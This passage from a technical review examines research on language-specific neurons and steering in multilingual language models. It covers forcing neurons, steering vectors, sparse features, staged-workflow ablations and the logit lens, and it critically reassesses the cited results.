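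| Model | No forcing | Top 1,000 neurons | Bottom 1,000 neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

English inflates the Llama 2 figures, because the model wrote English in 83% of texts without any forcing. In the other five languages, forcing raised the average share of texts in the target language from 0.8% to 25%, ranging from 7% for French to 50% for Chinese. Forcing has to overcome a much stronger default to English in Llama 2 than in the other two models, and 2,000 neurons are a smaller share of Llama 2's total. Forcing more neurons generally helped up to a limit between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, the text got worse and eventually became incoherent.

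The classifier can pass a poor text. For example, with its Spanish neurons forced on, XGLM wrote a list of South American countries that repeated many of them several times. BLOOM wrote Japanese in 97% of texts, although Japanese is not one of its official training languages. Kojima et al. suggest that some Japanese got into the training data by accident.

They next asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and forced on the neurons for the desired language. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. In Llama 2 7B, forcing on the German neurons raised the share of German outputs from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM and BLOOM, which had been easier to steer, translated far worse. XGLM produced German 38% of the time, often by writing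 the word "Deutsch", and had a BLEU of 0. BLOOM produced German 56% of the time, with a BLEU of 1.3.

Naming the language in the prompt worked much better than forcing neurons. When the prompt asked for German, Llama 2 wrote German 96% of the time and scored 32.8 BLEU. Also forcing the German neurons raised the share to 99% but cut BLEU to 24.4. For Japanese, the same combination cut BLEU from 24.3 to 19.7. Forcing holds each neuron at one value for every token, so it probably erases variation that the model uses when it is already writing in the right language.

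Kojima's group also tested prompts that asked for one language while they forced on the neurons of another. When the prompt asked for German, at most 3% of outputs were in the language whose neurons were forced on. The model must therefore represent the requested language in other components too, and these usually outweighed the 2,000 forced neurons. In the one exception, the prompt asked for Japanese, and forcing on the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time. Chinese and Japanese share more neurons in this model than other language pairs do.

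### Correcting answers in the wrong language

The largest Llama 2 model often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the activations of that language's neurons to their average for that language. The table shows the share of answers in the right language and GPT-4's average grade out of 10.

| Language | Right language: before | after | Grade: before | after |
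|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.87 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 0.73 | 0.90 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 2.91 |

Forcing almost eliminated the wrong-language answers. Quality rose by an average of only 0.16 points, though Tang's group describe the improvement as remarkable. The Indonesian grade rose by 0.12 points, less than the 0.26 it gained when they switched off random neurons. Only the Spanish gain is clearly larger than the changes random neurons produced. Forcing seems to have changed the language of the answers without improving their content much.

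In another example, Tang's group switched off the Spanish neurons and forced the Chinese ones on while the model answered a Spanish question about time management. The model answered in fluent Chinese, except that it began with the English word "Time". Since neither the question nor the target language was English, this is consistent with the model having a concept space that lies nearer to English, but it could also reflect how Chinese writers mix in English words.

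### Adding to activations instead of replacing them

Gurgurov and colleagues suspected that replacing activations destroys useful information, so they added each neuron's average for the target language to whatever value it already had:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is that average. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in a different language each time. They compared this with replacement and with adding the difference between the neuron's average in the target language and its average in the other 20. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language when they changed the largest set of neurons, which came from a 5% cut-off.

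| Intervention | Target neurons on | Also input-language neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Replace with the average | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Add the difference | 37.5 | 51.2 |

According to Gurgurov's group, adding works better than replacement because it is less disruptive. It may also work better because it activates the target language's neurons more strongly. Once the model has started writing in that language, these neurons are already active, so adding the average roughly doubles their activation, while replacement leaves it at the normal level.

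Forcing the output language succeeded more often for well-resourced languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German. It could also affect the content of an answer. When Gurgurov's group asked in Russian where the model was from and forced German, the model replied in German that it came from Germany. When they asked its name in French and forced Korean, it gave a common Korean name. Neither reply is a translation of an answer fixed in advance. However, such replies are more likely with questions like these, because a language model has no hometown.

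### Steering vectors and sparse features

A steering vector changes the hidden state directly, without selecting any neurons. To find one for each layer, Srivastav took the main directions along which hidden states vary in 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The intervention adds a multiple of it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

The unit vector *d* points toward the target language, Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it, and α sets the steering strength. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, with α = 5, steering English prompts toward Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. A random direction of the same length produced 2.7%. Steering Chinese prompts toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for a random direction.

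These are strong interventions, since α = 5 moves the hidden state by five times the usual distance between the languages. Steering at the last layer easily produced Chinese output, but the text tended to become repetitive. Srivastav describes the best outputs as fluent and faithful in meaning, but one of the Spanish examples begins with a misspelled word, omits the professor named in the prompt, and asks what the user's question is about. Steering worked better in an example from Llama 3.2 1B, where it turned a Spanish refusal of a harmful request into an English one.

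The best layer depends on the languages and the direction of the switch. In the 24-layer Qwen model, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 and was very difficult at layer 12, while switching from English to Spanish also worked in layers 5 to 7. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* found a similar dip in effectiveness when it forced neurons on in one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The effect was smallest at layer 10 and largest at layer 19.

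*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing the layer in advance. It builds a vector for each language from the difference between that language's average activations and those of the others, then correlates the vectors with one another. The score *f* is the share of variation that the vectors have in common, calculated from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix:

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

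The rule picks layers where *f* and *s* are equal, so about half of the variation is common to all the languages and half separates them. If a layer separates the languages too little, steering there is not specific to one language, and if it separates them too much, steering often lowers the quality of the text in a way the model cannot recover from.

The same study steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Most such dictionaries are learned from English text. The study trained otherwise identical dictionaries on English and on multilingual Wikipedia, and the multilingual ones steered better. The improvement was clear in Gemma 2 9B and smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

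*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) found a language's features using only about 100 sentences in that language. It kept the features active on every sentence, then discarded those also active on strings of random tokens, since such features respond to things like punctuation or spacing. At the layer examined in Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Removing a language's top two features from a layer raised prediction loss in that language and hardly affected others. English was again the exception, as removing its features had almost no effect in most layers.

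A handful of features can't be compared directly with thousands of neurons, because one feature can combine the output of many neurons. The steering results are easier to compare, because Wong and colleagues used Kojima's translation prompt without a named language. They scored each method by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU. XGLM's output of "Deutsch" would have scored zero on this measure. Across three models and twelve languages, their features had the highest average score, but beat the best competing method by at most 2.7 points.

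Wong and colleagues report that in CLaS-Bench, the benchmark for controlling output language, adding the difference between average hidden states consistently outperformed more complex methods. Gurgurov's group had found a version of this method slightly worse than adding the neurons' average activations, but they applied it only to LAPE neurons. Steering the whole hidden state can also use language information spread over many weakly selective neurons.

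Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They measured the probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of an answer. Steering raised this difference from −0.55 to 0.30, while an instruction to answer in Hindi raised it only to −0.23 and steering with random features to −0.49. The abstract reports better performance on four kinds of task, but the main results table shows a change of −0.01 in the task score. The table's caption lists LAPE neurons as a baseline, but the table has no row for them. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that steering cannot give a model competence it lacks.

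### Output language and competence

Steering can make a model seem better at a language when it has only become more likely to answer in that language. For example, a model might answer Indonesian questions in Indonesian 40% of the time, and half of those answers might be good. If steering raises the 40% to 99% and half of the Indonesian answers are still good, the share of questions that get a good answer in Indonesian rises from 20% to about 50%.

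*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested both control and competence in models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLMs families. Its best settings held each neuron at its median or highest sentence average in the target language, and it reports success rates above 90% in shifting the output. However, its definition of success is generous. It takes a factual sentence with the answer missing and computes

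$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer in target language}) - \log p(\text{answer in original language})$$

A shift counts as successful if δ rises at all, so raising the probability of the target answer from 0.01% to 0.02% would count even if the answer in the original language remained far more likely. With Indonesian sentences in Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the English neurons counted as a shift toward English in every case.

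The study's results on ordinary tests are a better guide to competence. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across its six models when the neurons for the test's language or for another language were forced on.

| Test | Same language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Resolving pronouns (XWinograd) | +0.2 | −5.5 |
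| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | −0.1 | −3.3 |

Some languages gained as much as 10 points, but the average gain was close to zero. Forcing English neurons on consistently lowered pronoun scores, and the study suggests that these neurons may take part in reasoning. But forcing other languages' neurons on also lowered scores on average, so the drop alone does not show that English has a special role.

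The translation results show more clearly that most of the benefit of forcing on a language's neurons came from setting the output language rather than improving the model's competence in it. When the prompt did not name the target language, the intervention raised BLEU in 80 of 96 combinations of language and model. When the prompt did name it, BLEU rose in only 30. Qwen2.5 7B gained 23.9 points in Indonesian with the vague prompt and 2.2 with the explicit one. With the explicit prompt, the intervention lowered BLEU in all six models for Haitian Creole, one of the languages most in need of improvement.

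Gurgurov and colleagues were more optimistic, finding improvements of up to 10–20% on translation, question answering, reading comprehension and XNLI. But some of these gains start from a very low base. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. Before the intervention, Mistral Nemo scored between 33% and 35% in every language, and Llama 3.1 scored 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu. A score of 13% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Intervening on almost any language's neurons improved the Hindi and Urdu scores, which would make sense if the intervention mainly changed how the model formatted its answers.

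Mondal and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their models on English examples of each task. On XNLI, holding the LAPE neurons of the tested language at their average changed Llama 3.1's scores by at most one point, but Mistral Nemo lost six points in Hindi. On XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, exact matches in Vietnamese and Hindi changed by at most three points. In Chinese they fell from 56% to 10% in Llama and from 47% to 24% in Mistral Nemo. Mistral Nemo's score for partly matching answers fell only from 74.9 to 74.0, so it could still find roughly the right phrase, but holding the neurons at their average had changed what it wrote.

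Mondal's group conclude that language-specific neurons also carry information needed for the task, and that setting them to a fixed value overwrites it. This fits a result from Kojima's group, in which translation quality fell when they forced German neurons on in a model that was already writing German.

### Training the neurons

Another way to help a weaker language is to train only its neurons. Zhao and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B, training about 0.1% of the model's parameters with next-token prediction on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average score on tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and summarization after training on 400 documents in a language. The English row averages the scores of the four resulting models, none of which saw any English in this training.

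| Language tested | No training | Random neurons trained | Language-specific neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

The four languages other than English gained about two points on average. The average gain was 3.6 points for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Doubling the training set from 400 to 800 documents worsened the results, which Zhao's group attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

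English gained 3.5 points, more than any of those four. Zhao's group take this as a sign that the neurons have distinct responsibilities for different languages. But the gain is hard to reconcile with strict specificity, because changing neurons that served only Swahili or Thai should not affect English. Their method does not exclude neurons that also matter for English, so the training probably changed some of those too.

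The comparison with random neurons rules out the Wikipedia text alone as the cause of the gains, because both sets were trained on the same 400 documents. But it doesn't control for how influential the neurons are. Zhao's method picks neurons that have a large effect on their layer's output, and training such neurons can change a model's behaviour much more than training typical ones. The gains might therefore come from training influential neurons, whether or not they are specific to the language.

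Mondal and colleagues found no benefit from training language-specific neurons. They trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both using LoRA, which learns a small correction to the original weights while leaving them unchanged. XNLI scores in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu stayed within half a point of the original, and training random neurons gave similar scores.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhao's group trained on text in the language they wanted to improve. Mondal's group trained on English examples of the task to test whether the skill would transfer, so the Urdu neurons were trained without any Urdu text. They also trained the attention layers in every run, and suggest that these layers were enough to learn the task. Their experiment is evidence against using these neurons to transfer a skill from English, but it gives little evidence about whether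 training on Urdu text would improve the model's Urdu.

A more direct test of Zhao's explanation would be to train the Thai neurons on Arabic text. If those neurons are specific to Thai, this should improve Arabic much less than giving the Arabic neurons the same training.

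## Switching off neurons stage by stage to test the workflow

Zhao and colleagues tested the translate-reason-translate account by switching off a language's neurons in one part of the model at a time and measuring which abilities declined. Later studies kept the idea of stages but described the middle layers differently. One also looked for the individual neurons that move a text from one stage to the next.

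### The workflow and its tests

Zhao and colleagues call their account MWork, for "multilingual workflow". Its stages are understanding in the early layers, task-solving in the middle layers and generation in the last layers. During task-solving, reasoning happens in English through attention, while the feed-forward parts supply knowledge from many languages.

The split between attention and feed-forward parts is based partly on neuron counts. In Mistral, attention has fewer language-specific neurons in the middle layers than elsewhere, while the feed-forward count stays about the same at every depth. Zhao's group took the drop in attention as a sign of reasoning in English, but attention that worked on language-neutral concepts would also have few neurons specific to any one language.

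They ran the tests on 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Mistral, with one benchmark for each ability:

- **Understanding:** XQuAD, questions about a passage
- **Reasoning:** MGSM, school mathematics
- **Knowledge:** X-CSQA, multiple-choice questions about common sense
- **Generation:** XLSum, one-sentence summaries of news articles

Each run switched off the neurons selected for one language (German, French, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) in certain layers, then tested the model in that language and in English. The English results below are therefore averages across the different languages' runs. None of the runs switched off the neurons selected for English.

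Zhao's group summarise each test with one number:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{English}} - \Delta_{\text{others}}$$

Each term on the right is the score after the intervention minus the score before it. If English falls by 1 point and the other languages fall by 8, Δ is −1 − (−8) = 7. A high value means that the neurons matter much more for the other languages than for English.

### Early layers

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on XQuAD, where the other languages are German, Chinese and Spanish.

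| Neurons switched off | Vicuna: English | Vicuna: others | Mistral: English | Mistral: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Late layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Random, early layers | 57.8 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 55.5 |

Switching off the early neurons had the effect MWork predicts. Scores in non-English languages fell by 7 to 8 points in both models, while English scores fell by about 1.

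However, Zhao's group had used some of the same results to decide where the early layers end. They tried the first four, six and eight layers and kept the setting that lowered Chinese XQuAD scores most while sparing English. They chose eight layers for Vicuna and six for Mistral. In Vicuna, the Chinese score fell by only 0.4 points with six layers but by 10.6 with eight.

The Chinese result is therefore not independent evidence, unlike the German and Spanish results. Scores in those two languages fell by an average of about 6.4 points in each model, while English scores fell by less than 2. Some early neurons seem to matter for understanding particular languages, which is equally consistent with conversion into English or into a shared concept space.

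### Middle layers

In Vicuna, switching off the middle-layer neurons hurt performance in every language. On XQuAD, English lost 16.6 points and the other languages lost 15.3. The figures here are calculated from the scores in the table, because a few of the changes that Zhao's group list, including a 15.9-point loss for English, do not match those scores. They conclude that the model relies on English to solve tasks.

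The losses show that English and the other languages use many of the same neurons. Switching off the Spanish set, the clearest case, lowered the Spanish score from 55.7 to 28.6 and the English score from 57.5 to 29.5, a 49% drop in each. These middle-layer neurons are called "Spanish" only because the detection method found them using Spanish text.

But shared use does not show that the model reasons in English. If the neurons processed English words and the model first translated Spanish into English, deactivating them would lower performance in both languages. The same would happen if the neurons processed concepts that belong to no language. Deactivation can show which languages depend on a neuron, but not what the neuron represents.

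*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. It used only English prompts to identify 3,000 neurons for each of several types of fact. Switching off the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on that type in nearly all of the five other languages tested. The paper interprets this as support for translation into English. However, English prompts would also identify language-neutral neurons, so the neurons it found are not necessarily specific to English.

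Mistral's XQuAD results are also less even than Vicuna's. Switching off its middle-layer neurons lowered the score by 3.9 points for English and 8.6 for the other languages, which means many of these neurons still matter more for the language used to select them. Unlike the mathematics test, the XQuAD test has no random set of middle-layer neurons for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of any loss comes from general damage.

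| Neurons switched off (MGSM) | Vicuna: English | Vicuna: others | Mistral: English | Mistral: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Middle layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Early and late layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| All except middle attention | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| Random, middle layers | 18.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 24.0 |

In Vicuna, English seems to suffer most from losing the middle-layer neurons, with a fall of 13.2 points against 9.7 for the other languages. But English also started much higher. As shares of the original scores, the losses are

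$$\frac{20.4 - 7.2}{20.4} \approx 65\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{13.1 - 3.4}{13.1} \approx 74\%$$

so the other languages lost more of what they had. The Δ score could never have shown this. Even if the model had failed every problem in the other languages, their average could have fallen by only 13.1 points, slightly less than English did.

In Mistral, switching off language-specific neurons in the middle layers lowered scores by 7.8 points in English and 7.9 in the other languages. Switching off random neurons in those layers lowered scores by 6.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. Subtracting these losses leaves an extra drop from the language-specific neurons of about 1 point in English and 5.6 in the other languages. This is hard to reconcile with a middle stage that relies only on mechanisms for processing English. It fits better with middle layers whose processing still differs partly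 by language, though some input or output processing may also take place there.

### Attention, feed-forward parts and knowledge

Zhao's group support their claim that attention does the reasoning with a run that switched off all the language-specific neurons except the attention neurons in the middle layers. English mathematics scores held up, while the other languages lost about 5 points in Vicuna and 8 in Mistral. But switching off only the early and late neurons caused nearly all of that loss. Switching off the middle-layer feed-forward neurons as well changed the other languages' scores by half a point at most.

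The knowledge test is more direct, because it separates the two parts of the middle layers.

| Neurons switched off (X-CSQA) | Vicuna: English | Vicuna: others | Mistral: English | Mistral: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 37.5 |
| Middle attention | 33.7 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 28.9 |
| Middle feed-forward | 57.5 | 37.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 |
| Random, middle feed-forward | 57.5 | 39.5 | 61.0 | 37.0 |

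Switching off the feed-forward neurons lowered scores mainly in the other languages, as MWork predicts, but only by about 2 points. This small loss could come from missing facts or from poorer understanding of the words in the question and answer options, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Switching off the attention neurons does much more damage, and English lost more than the other languages in both models. The strangest result came from Vicuna, where switching off the German set lowered the English score from 57.8 to 34.8 but the German score only from 43.8 to 43.4. If the model answered German questions with the same machinery it uses for English, the German score should have fallen sharply too. This would be good evidence against the literal version of the account if it held up elsewhere, but switching off the German set in Mistral lowered both scores, by 11.3 points in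 English and 7.7 in German. The Vicuna table also contains some arithmetic errors, so the Vicuna result may itself be wrong.

Zhao's group checked whether the neurons shared with English were general reasoning neurons. They repeated the Mistral run that left middle-layer attention on, this time also leaving on every neuron on the English list. The other languages still lost 6.1 points on mathematics, compared with 8.0 before. Most of the damage therefore came from neurons not on the English list. But this check did not cover middle-layer attention, where switching off other languages' neurons had harmed English most.

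### Late layers and the collapse of summarisation

Zhao's group switched off all the neurons specific to a language, in every layer at once, and had the model summarise news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. These neurons made up about 0.13% of the model's total. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. Vicuna's average fell from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed the averages by 0.1.

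So a tiny set of neurons can be essential for writing in a language. But the damage may not have been limited to that language. Many of the same neurons had mattered for English in the other tests, and the results do not include English summaries.

The collapse also doesn't support a separate generation stage. When Zhao's group switched off only the neurons in the late layers, the average fell to 25.7 in Vicuna and 24.3 in Mistral, which they list as losses of 1.1 and 1.5 points. The late layers therefore account for at most about 6% of the collapse in either model. The rest must come from earlier neurons, or from combined damage in several places, none of which would have caused the collapse alone.

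Zhao's group suggest that the late-layer test was milder because it switched off only neurons not associated with English. Their choice of layers may also explain the difference. They counted only the last two layers of Vicuna and the last three of Mistral as late. But in the smallest Llama 2, on which Vicuna is built, Tang's group found the upper peak of language-specific neurons at layer 27 of 32, which falls in MWork's task-solving stage. Zhao's group may therefore have counted neurons that help produce Spanish as neurons that help solve tasks.

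### Chinese Llama and the shared core

MWork allows the middle language to be one other than English. Zhao's group found that it was Chinese in Chinese Llama, which has a larger Chinese vocabulary and extra training on Chinese text and instructions. They based this on the words they decoded from the middle layers, which were mostly Chinese whatever the language of the instructions. They did not run the stage tests on this model.

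*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the MWork study's first author, later questioned the English part of the account. It applied the same detection approach to 20 models and six languages, including English. The paper calls a neuron shared if it is important in all six languages, and exclusive to a language if it is important in that language but not in all six. A neuron important in five languages would therefore count as exclusive to each of them.

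Within each family of models, newer generations had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones, and the shared neurons became more important. In older models such as Qwen1.5, switching off either kind did about the same damage per neuron. In Qwen2.5, switching off shared neurons raised perplexity in every language far more than switching off exclusive ones, often by several orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have a small core of neurons that aren't specific to any language.

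That core would look the same if it were English. The shared set includes only neurons that matter for English too, so it cannot separate English machinery used by everyone from language-neutral machinery used by everyone. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Suppose a model starts with a perplexity of 8, and one intervention raises its loss by 1 nat and another by 7. The second does seven times as much damage in loss, but about 640 times as much in perplexity:

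$$\frac{8(e^7 - 1)}{8(e - 1)} \approx 640$$

An increase of that size suggests the model can barely predict text. Shared neurons may be essential for abstract thought, as Chen and colleagues propose, or for something much more basic.

### A division into four stages

Zhang and colleagues remove translation into English from MWork and split its last stage in two. They base their stages on how many language-specific, language-related and general neurons there are at each depth in a model tuned for multilingual mathematics.

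| Stage | Specific and related neurons | General neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Many | Relatively few |
| Reasoning in a shared semantic space | Almost none | Dominant |
| Moving into the output languages | Many again | Fewest |
| Producing vocabulary | Total rises, but the two kinds move in opposite directions | Most |

The new finding is that general neurons are most numerous in the last layer. Under MWork, they should be scarce there, because the model becomes steadily more language-specific in the final stage. Zhang's group speculate that this reflects a vocabulary shared by all the languages. Their choice of text may also contribute, since solutions to mathematics problems contain digits and symbols that are the same in many languages.

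Zhang's group switched off neurons throughout the model rather than one stage at a time. They zeroed a language's specific neurons, then its specific and related neurons together, and then the general neurons as well. Zeroing the related neurons too did more damage to that language than zeroing the specific ones alone, but had little effect on other languages. Zeroing the English neurons had almost no effect on English. These results support sorting neurons into types, but they do not test whether the second stage reasons or the fourth produces vocabulary.

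*When Meanings Meet* (2026) criticizes research on shared components more broadly, noting that many neuron studies lack causal tests. The neuron counts here also can't show whether the model reasons in English or in a language-neutral space, because general neurons would dominate the middle layers either way. Layers with few language-specific neurons may also still contain substantial language information, as Martins and Dunn's classifier results suggest.

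A training experiment in the same study offers indirect evidence for sharing. Zhang's group trained the model to prefer Chinese and German answers that a translation system judged close to the model's English answers. Accuracy on MGSM also rose in languages left out of this training, from 59.2% to 71.2% in Russian and from 50.4% to 59.2% in Swahili. On average, a language lost about 37 specific neurons and gained more than 200 related ones, whether or not it was used in training. The new related neurons might explain why the improvement spread, but Zhang's group did not switch them off to test this.

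### Neurons that move text between stages

MWork identifies the layers where conversion happens, but not the mechanism. Tezuka and Inoue propose one in their transfer neurons hypothesis. Each feed-forward neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state, so some neurons could move that state from one language's region toward a shared region, or back out. They call the neurons that move it into the shared region Type-1 and those that move it out Type-2.

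To find them, Tezuka and Inoue first estimate the centre of each region. For a language's region at a given layer, this is the average hidden state of 1,000 sentences at their final token. For the shared region, they average the midpoints between each sentence's hidden state and that of its English translation. They chose English as the reference because earlier work had pointed to it, so they assume a link with English and do not test it.

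A neuron's score is how much closer its contribution brings the hidden state to the target centre *C*:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left[\cos(h_s + c_{s,i},\, C) - \cos(h_s,\, C)\right]$$

Here $h_s$ is the hidden state for sentence *s* just before the feed-forward part, and $c_{s,i}$ is what neuron *i* adds to it. Type-1 neurons are the 1,000 with the highest scores in layers 1 to 20, where scores are computed with the shared centre. Type-2 neurons are the top 1,000 in layers 21 to 32, where scores are computed with the language's own centre.

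A neuron can score high without moving a sentence between languages. Suppose a state has two numbers, where the first represents something all sentences share and the second separates English (+1) from Japanese (−1). The shared centre is at (10, 0) and a Japanese sentence is at (3, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0.949. One neuron moves the sentence toward English, to (3, −0.75). Another moves it to (4, −1), which only strengthens the shared part. Both raise the similarity to 0.970, so they get the same score. The Type-1 list could therefore include neurons that every sentence needs.

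The results in Llama 3 8B suggest that it does. With the Type-1 neurons zeroed, the average hidden state at layer 20 had almost no similarity to its normal value (cosines between −0.15 and 0.06), and the model wrote gibberish. Its large losses on factual questions, described earlier, are therefore weak evidence for a conversion stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, before and after zeroing each language's Type-1 neurons.

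| Model | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 → 0 | 21.2 → 0 | 27.1 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.5 → 7.2 | 15.9 → 4.5 | 24.6 → 14.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 26.5 → 16.9 | 27.0 → 18.5 | 32.1 → 23.7 |

Even random guessing would get some answers right, so a score of zero probably means that Llama stopped giving valid answers. The results for Mistral and Aya are more informative. Their average hidden states stayed fairly close to normal, with cosines of 0.83 or more, yet they lost between about 25% and 70% of their scores. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers changed scores by less than half a point in all three models.

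Japanese and Korean lost a larger share than French in both Mistral and Aya, as one would expect if languages distant from English need more conversion. But on the factual questions, Italian lost the most in all three models, so the pattern depends on the test or the languages. Neither test has an English comparison.

Tezuka and Inoue also tested whether the model still represented translations similarly when neurons were switched off. Normally, the middle-layer states of an English sentence and its translation are much more similar than those of two unrelated sentences. Zeroing the Type-1 neurons sharply reduced that difference, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. This supports the idea that Type-1 neurons help align meanings across languages, though in Llama the model's general breakdown could also explain the result. The alignment was already incomplete before any neurons were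 zeroed, as Japanese and Korean states never fully merged with those of the other languages, even in the middle layers.

### What Type-2 neurons do to the output

The evidence that models leave the shared space is better, because Type-2 neurons are more selective. Most of them are in the final layer, and their activations correlate more strongly with the input language than those of Type-1 neurons. In Mistral, when the Japanese Type-2 neurons were zeroed, the average Japanese state in the final layer had a similarity of 0.75 to its normal value. When the Dutch, Korean or Italian ones were zeroed, the similarity was 0.91 or higher. Type-1 neurons showed no such difference, and the similarity for Japanese was 0.85 to 0.88 whichever language's neurons were zeroed.

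Tezuka and Inoue then had the models write longer answers with the Type-2 neurons zeroed. Some answers were in the wrong language but still addressed the question. When asked in Japanese to write an email apologising for a missed deadline, Llama wrote a suitable email in English. Mistral wrote a complaint to a seller in English instead of Italian. Aya answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese, and mixed Japanese words into a Korean answer about overpopulation.

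These cases are consistent with a late stage that sets the language after the model has worked out much of the content. The Chinese answer is hard to explain if the model literally translates an English answer, because removing that last step should leave English. But Chinese and Japanese share characters, so the remaining neurons may have produced Chinese because its script was the closest available.

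Tezuka and Inoue give examples of the switches, not a measured rate. They read 50 answers per language, using machine translation for the languages they do not know well. Many of Llama's answers were gibberish, and Aya's contained a lot of repetition.

### Where the stages begin and end

These studies use the same three-part picture but divide the layers very differently.

| Study and model | Input | Middle | Output |
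|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Vicuna (32 layers) | 1–8 | 9–30 | 31–32 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral (32 layers) | 1–6 | 7–29 | 30–32 |
| Tezuka and Inoue, three models (32 layers) | 1–20 | No separate range | 21–32 |

One study assigns layer 15 of Mistral to task-solving, while Tezuka and Inoue include it in their search for input neurons. Their ranges only mark where they searched, but they found many Type-1 neurons in the middle layers as well as the first layers. Conversion and problem-solving may therefore overlap, in which case switching off a block of layers would always damage both.

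*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tests the stages without switching off any neurons. It divides a 24-layer model into blocks of 10, 6 and 8 layers, then combines blocks from the finished model with blocks saved earlier in training. At every checkpoint after the first 10 billion training tokens, the combined model performed better than the original checkpoint, by up to 30% of the finished model's performance. Blocks from different points in training can evidently work together, so the format they use to pass information must settle fairly early. But the study takes its three blocks from the staged account and does not compare them with other ways of dividing the layers.

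## Reading intermediate layers as words

Researchers often study what the middle layers represent with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier hidden state. The lens can still produce English words when the model's input and output are in other languages. This is the best-known evidence that multilingual models work in English, but it has more than one explanation.

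### The final step, applied early

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It is possible because the hidden state has the same length after every layer. For the hidden state $h^{(j)}$ after layer *j*, it gives

$$p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)$$

Here *norm* rescales the state to the size the output step normally receives, and *U* is the model's output matrix, with one row per token. The method needs no training.

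Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the smallest Llama 2 model, "flower" is the top-ranked word at several middle layers, although the prompt contains no English. At the last layer, the top-ranked word is 花.

The hidden state they read belongs to the final quotation mark, so it shows which word the model is leaning toward writing next, not how the model has represented the French input word. This kind of evidence is mainly about the second half of the translate-reason-translate account.

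### Llama 2 at three sizes

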